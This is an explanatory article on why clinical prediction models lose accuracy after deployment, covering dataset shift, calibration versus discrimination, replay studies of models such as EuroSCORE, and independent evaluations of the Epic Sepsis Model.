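# Post-deployment performance decay of clinical prediction models

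## Clinical prediction models and the ways their accuracy can change

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a defined event, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), cardiac arrest or death. Some of these models are short equations. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives two well-known examples: EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and QRISK3, which estimates the risk of heart disease or stroke over the next ten years. Others are machine-learning systems that run inside the electronic health record (EHR) and update each inpatient's risk as new readings arrive. Some hospitals build their own models, while others buy one, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of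 COVID-19 led to spike* (University of Michigan) calls widely implemented.

Developers fit a model to the records of past patients, and hospitals then apply it to new patients. Over time the patient population ages, treatments improve and laboratories replace their equipment, while the model usually stays the same. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that revisions are rare and tend to come at arbitrary times, so staff may act on inaccurate risk estimates for years before anyone checks them. A model can also perform worse than expected from its first day in a new hospital, before anything there has changed.

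### From patient record to alert

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman is in hospital with a kidney infection. On her first afternoon, nurses enter her temperature, heart rate and breathing rate into the EHR, and the laboratory adds a white-cell count. The model combines these with her age and past diagnoses to estimate a 20% risk of sepsis within the next day. This is above the hospital's decision threshold of 15%, so the software alerts her nurse. The nurse examines her and calls a doctor, who may start antibiotics or decide that nothing has changed.

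Two days later her chart shows whether she met the hospital's definition of sepsis. Anyone checking the model compares its prediction with this recorded outcome, called the label. The two-day wait is the label delay. The label can mislead because, if antibiotics prevent sepsis, the record shows a high score followed by no sepsis, which makes the prediction look wrong.

The choice of threshold reflects a judgement about the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. At 15%, the hospital's limit is between five and six.

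### Measures of accuracy

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who have the event from patients who do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, AUROC would stay the same, although even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible threshold for major surgery.

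Other measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, so it is the measure staff notice in their daily work as they respond to alerts. In a test of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, the model flagged 578 women at a 10% threshold, and 414 of them had a malignancy. Sensitivity was 414/434, or 95%, and PPV was 414/578, or 72%.

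Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Of all the patients with a score of 20%, about one in five should have the event. Analysts usually summarise calibration with a line fitted to the outcomes:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If b is 1 and a is −0.5, all predictions are too high, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event only about 13% of the time. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have the event 67% of the time, and patients with a predicted risk of 20% have it 33% of the time. Analysts often estimate a and b separately. They fix b at 1 to estimate a, which then shows whether predicted risks are too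 high or too low on average, and they let both vary to estimate b.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In one group of 894 women, ADNEX ranked patients by risk well, with an AUROC of 0.91, and had a calibration slope of 0.93. But the risks it predicted were too low, with a calibration intercept of 0.81 and 23% more malignant tumours than predicted.

PPV has a further peculiarity, which is that it depends on how common the event is:

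PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / (sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate))

Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%, and 7% of patients develop sepsis. Out of 10,000 patients, 700 have sepsis and the model flags 420 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 9,300, producing 1,395 false alarms, so PPV is 420/1,815, or about 23%. If the event rate falls to 2% while the model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, it flags 120 of the 200 patients with sepsis and 1,470 of the other 9,800. PPV drops to 120/1,590, or about 7.5%, which means that about one in thirteen of the alerts nurses receive is correct, down from about one in four.

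### Kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) sorts its causes into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. That scheme suits a hospital committee that has to notice changes, but asking which statistical relationship has changed is more useful for working out the effect on accuracy. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026) gives formal definitions of this kind for changes in the patients, in the event rate and in the relation between inputs and outcome. Changes in how data are recorded need separate treatment, because they can alter the data while the patients stay the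 same.

#### Changed patients

The mix of inputs changes, but a patient with given inputs has the same risk as before. Elayan and colleagues (2025) mention new facilities that bring patients with different demographics into a health system. If the invented woman's hospital opens such a facility, someone with her age and readings still has a 20% risk, but the hospital sees more or fewer people like her. Calibration should therefore hold. AUROC can rise or fall because it depends on how widely the patients' risks are spread, and patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

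Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the part of this about calibration for a model that was initially perfectly calibrated, provided the new patients fall within the range of the old ones. If the model was wrong for some kinds of patient, and the hospital now sees more of them, average calibration will worsen too.

#### Changed event rate

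An event can become more or less common while the characteristics of patients who have it, and of those who don't, stay the same. This would happen with sepsis, for example, if a winter with many severe infections were followed by a spring with few. Van Amsterdam shows that the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, but it is no longer well calibrated.

By Bayes' rule, if the rate falls from 7% to 2%, as in the PPV example, every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, (0.02/0.98) / (0.07/0.93), or about 0.27. If the model was well calibrated at the old rate, the invented woman's true risk is now about 6%, but her score is still 20% and still triggers an alert. In the calibration equation, the slope stays at 1 and the intercept drops to the logarithm of 0.27, about −1.3. Recalibration, which adjusts the output risks to current event rates without rebuilding the model,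 can correct this by subtracting 1.3 from every logit. Elayan and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, define the shift slightly differently, by holding the mix of inputs fixed and changing everyone's baseline risk, but that error also affects the intercept.

The fixed 60% and 85% in the PPV example are a simplification. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* treats disease as a continuous quantity with a cut-off. As the average patient gets healthier, the event rate falls and more of the remaining cases lie close to the cut-off, where they are harder to detect. Sensitivity drops and specificity rises, with a variation of 30% in the paper's illustration.

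#### Changed relation between inputs and outcome

The same inputs can come to imply a different risk. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe an analysis of cardiovascular risk predictions that became miscalibrated over the years. Patients of a given age and medical history no longer developed heart disease as often as they once had, and the investigators thought the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol, best explained the change.

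If a new treatment lowers everyone's odds by the same proportion, only the intercept changes. If it helps some patients much more than others, the model's weights are wrong, the slope can change, and AUROC is likely to fall because the ranking is out of date. Correcting the average prediction by updating the intercept is then not enough. In the simulations in Elayan and colleagues' 2026 paper, updating the intercept alone performed poorly when the associations between predictors and outcome had shifted. Adjusting the slope as well doesn't change the order of patients, so it cannot restore lost discrimination.

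#### Changed recording or measurement

A model's accuracy can change when the recorded measurements change, even if the patients and their illnesses stay the same. Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, simulated this for a model that predicts low blood sugar within the next hour from a wearable glucose sensor. On unaltered test data, its AUROC was 0.946 and its sensitivity was 90%. They then added 20 mg/dL to every reading, as a badly calibrated sensor might. AUROC did not drop notably, but sensitivity fell significantly, because the patients' ranking by predicted risk stayed roughly the same while too few of them crossed the threshold. Random noise of only 5%, by contrast, lowered AUROC and sharply reduced specificity, since noisy readings resemble sudden falls in blood sugar.

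Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that stricter measurement than the developers used can make a model perform worse. They also describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When investigators compared patients matched on personal characteristics and on hospital variables such as the make of scanner, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from these variables, some of which can change when a hospital buys new equipment.

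Labels can also shift. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite the move from the Sepsis-2 definition, which relied on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which relies on failing organs. Billing rules can have a similar effect. Finlayson and colleagues report a study in which new US payment codes produced a 2.8-fold rise in recorded severe sepsis almost immediately. A model evaluated before and after such a change would appear to perform differently even if it scored patients exactly as before.

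The table sets out what each kind of shift tends to do when it occurs alone and the threshold stays put.

| Kind of shift | AUROC | Calibration | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed patients | Moves either way | Holds if it was good for all kinds of patient | Moves | Moves |
| Changed event rate | Holds | Intercept moves, slope holds | Holds | Rises or falls with the rate |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | Often falls | Intercept moves, and often the slope | Can move | Moves |
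| Changed recording or measurement | Can hold under a constant offset, falls with noise | Usually moves | Usually moves | Usually moves |

Butler and colleagues think that shifts usually occur in combination in healthcare, and they warn that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and analysts reweight the data to allow for a different mix of patients. This barely helps, because the hospital uses different monitoring equipment and the readings need correcting.

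The evidence for the pattern in the table is also limited. Van Amsterdam expected AUROC to vary more between settings for models that forecast future events than for models that diagnose a present disease. In a registry of cardiovascular models, the variance was about eight times as large for the forecasting models. But only 16 of the 1,170 tests involved diagnostic models, and the registry had no usable figures on calibration. A sepsis model is also hard to place in this scheme because it may combine causes of illness, such as age, with effects, such as fever.

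### Decay and the validation gap

Decay is a fall in a deployed model's accuracy over time at the same site. A validation gap occurs when a model is less accurate at another site than its developer reported, and it may exist from the first day of use. For example, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis with an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

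Such gaps are common, and they are not entirely due to faulty models. Van Calster and colleagues, in the 2023 article, cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in external validation, which uses patients from a site or period that the developers had not used. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the external figure to 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore arose because the test patients were more similar to one another, as might be expected since their data came from clinical trials.

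Now suppose that a developer reports an AUROC of 0.82, a hospital switches the model on in 2020, and an independent team tests it there in 2024 and finds 0.70. The shortfall of 0.12 is the sum of two quantities:

total shortfall = (reported AUROC − local AUROC at launch) + (local AUROC at launch − local AUROC now)

The first bracket is the validation gap and the second is decay. The team has measured only the total. The model may have scored 0.70 in that hospital from the start and never decayed, or it may have started at 0.82 and fallen to 0.70 over four years. It could also have started at 0.65 and improved. A single test can't distinguish these histories because it doesn't measure the local AUROC at launch.

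The size of a calibration error also does not show whether a change of place or a change of time caused it. *Validation of prediction models*, a study of patients in hospital with heart failure, found that baseline risk varied substantially between centres and between time periods, while the effects of the predictors hardly varied. Either change can therefore move the calibration intercept away from zero.

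A hospital can tell the two apart by measuring the model's accuracy locally at launch and again later, at the same site and with the same definition of the outcome. It can get the first measurement by silent running, in which the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores. Each measurement needs enough events to be useful. Van Calster and colleagues quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, which at an event rate of 2% means 5,000 to 10,000 patients per measurement.

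## Studies that replay old models on later patients

A hospital with old records can make both measurements retrospectively, even for a model it never used. Researchers fit a model to records from some early years and freeze it. They then score patients from each later year, whose outcomes are already on file, and plot accuracy over time. The method is cheap and the samples can be very large, but it is still uncommon. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that none took time into account. Researchers usually split patients from all years at random into training and test sets, so a model tested on patients from 2008 has already been trained on other patients from 2008.

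There are two ways to express the loss:

own decline = AUROC(old model, early patients) − AUROC(old model, later patients)

age effect = AUROC(new model, later patients) − AUROC(old model, later patients)

The first figure reflects both the ageing of the model and any change in how hard the patients are to rank. The second avoids this problem because both models score the same patients, but it also includes whatever the new model gains from having more training data.

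### Heart surgery and the Veterans Affairs hospitals

Van Calster and colleagues describe the classic case, in which researchers applied EuroSCORE to 317,292 heart operations recorded in a British registry from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died in hospital, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. Deaths fell from about three quarters of the predicted number to little more than a third. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

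Predictions rose because surgeons were operating on people with more risk factors. The patients' average age went from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share of operations that were simple coronary bypasses fell from 67.5% to 51.2%. Meanwhile, surgery became safer, which a formula with fixed weights could not reflect. The gap between predicted and actual deaths also widened among patients in their seventies, so ageing does not explain all of it. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers UK operations from 2002 to 2016, reports that the average prediction for this group rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while hospital deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

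Lowering every prediction by the same factor would have fixed the average but left errors for some kinds of patients. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) let the model's weights change over time. The weight for urgent surgery was fairly stable, but poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the thoracic aorta came to carry less risk than the fixed model assumed.

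A revised model, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, applied it to 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Quarterly deaths ranged from 50% to 95% of the number predicted, and AUROC averaged 0.86. The model predicted too many deaths from the beginning, but its performance did not change substantially, even though the share of planned operations dropped from 75% to 54%. At a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, the same model predicted too few deaths. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports about 2.5 times as many deaths there as predicted, with an excess in every year from 2019 to 2025 and no significant trend. The centre had only 9 to 24 deaths a year, so the study could have missed a moderate trend. Both results still look mainly like validation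 gaps, because the errors were present from the start of each study period.

The Veterans Affairs studies tested whether the performance of newer kinds of model decays less. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built models to predict kidney injury arising in hospital, using patients admitted in 2003 to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, which treat former soldiers. They then applied the models to patients admitted up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, AUROC remained at roughly 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

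If only the event rate had changed, the calibration intercept would have dropped by 0.23, and a predicted risk of 20% would have meant a true risk of about 16.5%. With an alert threshold of 15%, the model would have triggered unwarranted alerts only for patients with predicted risks between 15% and about 18%, whose true risk was below the threshold. The real error was probably larger, because patients were also getting older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which would tend to raise predictions, as it did with EuroSCORE.

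*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven modelling methods on this task and on predicting death within 30 days of admission. Calibration worsened for all seven, while discrimination held. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than the regressions. But for predicting death, a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks its weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

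### Sudden losses when the records change

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive-care records. Researchers use these records through a public database, MIMIC-III, which disguises the dates. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, got permission to see the real years and replayed 21,877 intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether a patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days.

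In the version of the test most favorable to the models, they retrained every model each year on all earlier data, but performance still dropped when the software changed. For predicting death, AUROC fell from its level in 2003, the first test year, by as much as 0.29 for a random forest, 0.13 for logistic regression, and 0.22 and 0.18 for two kinds of neural network. For predicting length of stay, the random forest's AUROC fell by 0.10.

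The cause was a change in the item numbers used to store measurements. The old system stored heart rate under 211, for example, and the new one stored it under 220045. A model trained on the old records therefore had weights for columns that were now empty and no useful weights for the new columns. Retraining could not help until the training data included enough records from the new system. Most of the models were slow to recover, and the one that did begin to recover needed about two years of new data.

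Nestor and colleagues then had experts sort the 181 raw items into 68 clinical groups, so that both heart-rate codes fed one input. The random forest's largest drop in AUROC shrank from 0.29 to 0.06, and logistic regression's from 0.13 to 0.01. Software that grouped items automatically by their descriptions helped some models but did not prevent the random forest's decline. On raw items, the random forest's AUROC was 0.82 in the usual shuffled test but averaged 0.76 over successive unseen years, so the shuffled test alone would have hidden much of the problem.

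The 0.29 is best read as the effect of changing the codes without reconnecting any of the model's inputs. A hospital with a live model would presumably have had to reconnect those inputs when it changed software, and the loss of performance would have depended on how many it missed.

Zhou and colleagues ran their replay on a later version of the Boston database that leaves out the old software's records. AUROC for predicting death in intensive care was relatively stable between 2009 and 2020. This suggests that the change in recording had harmed performance far more than a decade of gradual change in patients and treatment. However, the database gave each patient's date only to within three years, which could hide a sudden drop.

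They found another abrupt loss in models predicting five-year survival for patients in a US cancer registry. In 1988 the registry introduced a new set of coded fields describing how far a tumour had spread, and AUROC rose sharply. In 2003 it dropped those fields, and several models lost much of the gain. For lung cancer, models trained only on the latest four years of data depended on the new fields. Models trained on the full history declined less, probably because they had also learned from patients without those fields.

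In October 2015, US hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied how this and other changes affected models that predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit. Using psychiatric patients' records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, they trained models on data up to successive years and tested them all on patients from 2020. An ordinary logistic regression trained on all data up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one trained on data up to 2015.

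That loss of 0.064 is much smaller than the worst loss in Boston. The comparison is loose, but one likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues had already translated the suicide models' diagnosis codes into broader groups covering both editions, much as the Boston experts had grouped the intensive-care items. Other things also changed in the four years between the two training sets. The hospitals' codes also defined the outcome, so a change in how staff recorded suicide attempts could have altered the labels.

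Their proposed remedy, ADAPT, gives the model some resistance to future change. It fits a separate model to each past year, considers mixtures of these models that still work reasonably well on current patients, and picks the final model with the best worst-case result across those mixtures. On 2020 patients, ADAPT scored between 0.862 and 0.909, even with training data up to ten years old.

Xiong and colleagues also averaged the effect of model age over many pairs of years, expressing it as a percentage of how far the new model's AUROC exceeded 0.5, the level of guessing. The ordinary regression trained on all past years lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. Its average AUROC when new was 0.800, so the eight-year loss was about 0.036 in AUROC. ADAPT lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. A model trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% after eight years.

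### Two recent replays with a steady AUROC

Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, used answers to a large US health survey instead of hospital records. They trained a model on 379,903 respondents from 2016 to predict who had lost six or more teeth, using 19 facts such as age, income, smoking and diabetes. They then replayed it on respondents from every second year up to 2024. AUROC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, the ratio of observed to predicted cases fell from 1.01 to 0.79, and the calibration intercept fell from 0.01 to −0.36.

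Severe tooth loss had become less common, falling from 20.2% of respondents to 16.3%, but the ratio of 0.79 implies that the model's average prediction in 2024 was still nearly 21%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), improved from 0.094 to 0.090 over the eight years. This score tends to fall when an event becomes rarer. A team watching only AUROC and the Brier score would have seen little sign of this overprediction.

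The second replay shows the practical consequences a calibration error can have. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate each emergency patient's chance of admission from what the triage nurse recorded on arrival. They trained it on 133,814 visits to the emergency department of a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then replayed it, quarter by quarter, on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

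The model's AUROC rose from 0.860 in the original data to an average of 0.875 afterwards, but its estimates of the number of beds needed, which bed managers rely on, became less accurate. Each estimate is the sum of the predicted probabilities for everyone in the department. The average daily error was close to zero in the original data and 7.4 beds in the replay, with quarterly values from 0.5 to 13.1. The hospital admitted around 62 of its roughly 210 emergency patients a day, so the typical error was about 12% of daily admissions.

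Adding up the probabilities makes this kind of fault easy to see. If every patient's probability is three percentage points too high, AUROC stays the same, but the forecast for 210 patients is about six beds too high. The near-zero figure in the original data suggests that overestimates on some days cancel underestimates on others in this measure. If so, it shows bias but understates the typical daily error. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

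### Does calibration fail first?

Researchers often say that calibration fails before discrimination. The replays support this for gradual change, but they say little about sudden change.

| Model and years | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Death after heart surgery (EuroSCORE), 2001–2011 | Stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 | Deaths fell from about three quarters of the predicted number to 37% |
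| Kidney injury, Veterans Affairs, 2003–2012 | Stayed around 0.75 | Growing overestimation |
| Severe tooth loss, 2016–2024 | 0.864 to 0.850 | Observed-to-predicted ratio from 1.01 to 0.79 |
| Emergency admission, 2018–2023 | 0.860 originally, 0.875 on average later | Average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.012 to 0.047 |
| Death in intensive care, 2003–2012, raw items | Fell by up to 0.29 despite yearly retraining | Not reported |
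| Cancer survival, 1975–2013 | Abrupt drop around 2003 | Not reported |
| Suicide attempt, tested on 2020 patients | 0.888 with training data to 2019, 0.824 with data to 2015 | Not reported |

In the first three rows, the event became rarer while the model's predictions stayed level or rose. One would expect this where care or health habits improve. A lower event rate by itself changes calibration but not AUROC.

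The last three rows don't show whether ranking or calibration fails first, because the researchers reported only how well the models ranked patients. In the suicide study, the team could not have measured calibration directly, because they sampled 20 patients without an attempt for each patient with one, which set the event rate artificially. In Boston, calibration very probably failed together with ranking when the software changed, because the calibration slope falls below 1 if a model's ranking collapses while its predictions remain as spread out as before.

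A steady AUROC can also hide some loss of discrimination. In the Perth replay, the models that Williams and colleagues kept retraining averaged an AUROC of 0.893, while the frozen model averaged 0.875 on the same patients. The patients had apparently become easier to rank, and the frozen model benefited only partly. It is unclear how much of the 0.018 difference comes from the frozen model's age and how much from the retrained models' larger training sets.

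### What retraining recovered

Retraining in Perth roughly halved the errors. With an update every six months, the average daily bed error fell from 7.4 to 4.0, and the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.047 to 0.026. Updating every three months did no better, with a bed error of 4.5 and a gap of 0.028. Williams and colleagues formally compared the two schedules they tried and found no difference, so updating every six months was enough for this hospital.

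Even so, the bed error of the retrained models rose over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that each update used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little influence. By early 2022, the latest quarter would have made up only about 4% of the training records. They didn't test recalibration, which might have recovered much of the lost accuracy with less effort.

Zhou and colleagues found that, across six data sources, training on the full history of patients was generally more reliable as models aged than training only on recent patients. In several sources the larger sample seems to have been the reason, because a full-history set cut down to the size of the recent one did about as well as the recent one. The exception was a national file of 941,140 patients in hospital with COVID-19, where the disease and its treatment were changing fast, the model had few inputs, and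 even a short window held plenty of patients.

Their comparison somewhat favors retraining. In their test, a model launched in 1990 can learn from the five-year survival of cancer patients diagnosed that year, which nobody could know until 1995. With a label delay that long, a newly retrained model is already several years out of date.

The choice of model also made some difference. In the shuffled test, neural networks had or tied for the highest AUROC for breast, colon and lung cancer. In the replay, plain logistic regression overtook them once the models were about 30 years old for breast cancer, 5 for colon and 4 for lung. In the Veterans Affairs results, by contrast, neural networks drifted less than regressions. Both findings can be true, because the Veterans Affairs results concern calibration, while the cancer results concern ranking in a registry whose fields were added and removed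 over time.

The studies also differ on when to update models. Hickey and colleagues concluded that heart-surgery models need either periodic refitting or weights that update continuously. Davis and colleagues advised hospitals to respond to periods of rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates. The Boston results support that advice, since yearly retraining did not prevent the collapse in performance, although the fix that worked there was mapping the old codes to the new ones. A fixed schedule did reasonably well for slow drift like that in Perth.

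### What a replay leaves out

Researchers built most of these models for the study and never used them in care, so the results cannot show that a patient came to harm or that staff would have missed the problem. A nurse might have noticed within days that alerts had stopped after a software change, and a bed manager might have started correcting by hand a forecast that was seven beds out every morning. But a steady rise in false alarms might have passed as normal for years. A replay also leaves out the effect of clinicians acting on a live model's scores, which changes some of the outcomes used to judge the model.

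EuroSCORE is the main exception, since surgeons and patients used it to weigh up operations, and health services used it to compare surgical results after allowing for how ill the patients were. By 2011 it predicted an average death rate of 7.6%, while the actual rate was 2.8%. A surgical unit with a typical mix of patients could have had twice the national death rate (5.6%) and still appeared to do better than expected.

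## Independent tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

Unlike most of the models in the replays, which were never used in patient care, the Epic Sepsis Model was already scoring patients in hundreds of US hospitals when outside researchers began publishing tests of it. The model comes with the EHR software of its developer, Epic Systems, which supplies 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

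Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. Its inputs include demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). Epic fitted the model to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

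Epic released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model had 170 customers by 2021, which together ran hundreds of hospitals. Epic's documents for customers gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes this range as a confidence interval from three sites, with no central estimate.

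### The Michigan study of 2021

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed the model. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning there, noticed that no one had independently checked it. In 2021 he, Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019.

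Their definition of sepsis combined the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a second set of criteria. The second set required a diagnosis code for sepsis, two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours of one another. About 7% of the hospitalizations (2,552) met this definition. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

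Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18% of hospitalizations. Its sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation gives a figure of 15 for a policy of one alert per patient. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis in the next four hours.

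An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet acted. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 had received antibiotics by three hours after onset and 183 had not. Doctors also gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed, so about 680 patients were neither flagged nor treated in time. Treatment was therefore late for roughly 870 patients. The model flagged about a fifth of them, and it flagged 38 patients in total for each late-treated patient it found.

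### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement reported in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also objected that the study ignored the analysis and tuning that should precede live use, and said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

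The threshold argument does not explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold. A higher threshold would also have lowered sensitivity below 33%. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as having static coefficients, so a hospital could tune when and for whom alerts fired but could not refit the weights to its own patients. Epic is right about the 183 patients, but its statement omits that they were among 6,971 flagged hospitalizations.

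Epic rejected the charge of secrecy too. Administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and accuracy figures were on a website for customers. Hospitals could therefore check the model, although outsiders could not easily do so.

Epic told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023) in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began, but they caution that it used billing codes to identify sepsis. Staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives.

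### The dispute over the label

Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic "isn't wrong" but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary across hospitals and departments. Epic also set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

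Whether an alert counts as early or late can depend on how onset is defined. Suppose that the 71-year-old woman with the kidney infection meets the clinical criteria for sepsis at 8 a.m., her score crosses the threshold at 10 and her doctor orders antibiotics at 11. The alert came an hour early if onset is when the doctor ordered antibiotics, but two hours late, and so counts as a miss, if onset is when she met the criteria.

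Tests that use billing codes give better results. Cull and colleagues, who used diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. But their patients came from a different health system from Michigan's, so the difference of 0.20 between the two results cannot be attributed entirely to the label.

### Scores from before doctors suspected sepsis

In a later study at Michigan, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues used the scores that version 1 had given about 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They kept the patients and the model the same and changed only which scores they counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 with scores from the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.62, close to the 0.63 of the 2021 study, with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis.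 It was 0.53 with only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

Dutta and colleagues cite an even lower figure from the same work for scores from before treatment began, 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing.

This is probably because the model's inputs reflected what doctors already suspected. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders cultures and antibiotics, the orders enter the EHR, and the score rises. The model then ranks patients well, but mostly because the score reflects a judgement a doctor has already made. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, thought Epic might have built in this dependence unintentionally. Wong and colleagues also list the use of antibiotics as an input among the probable reasons for version 1's poor results.

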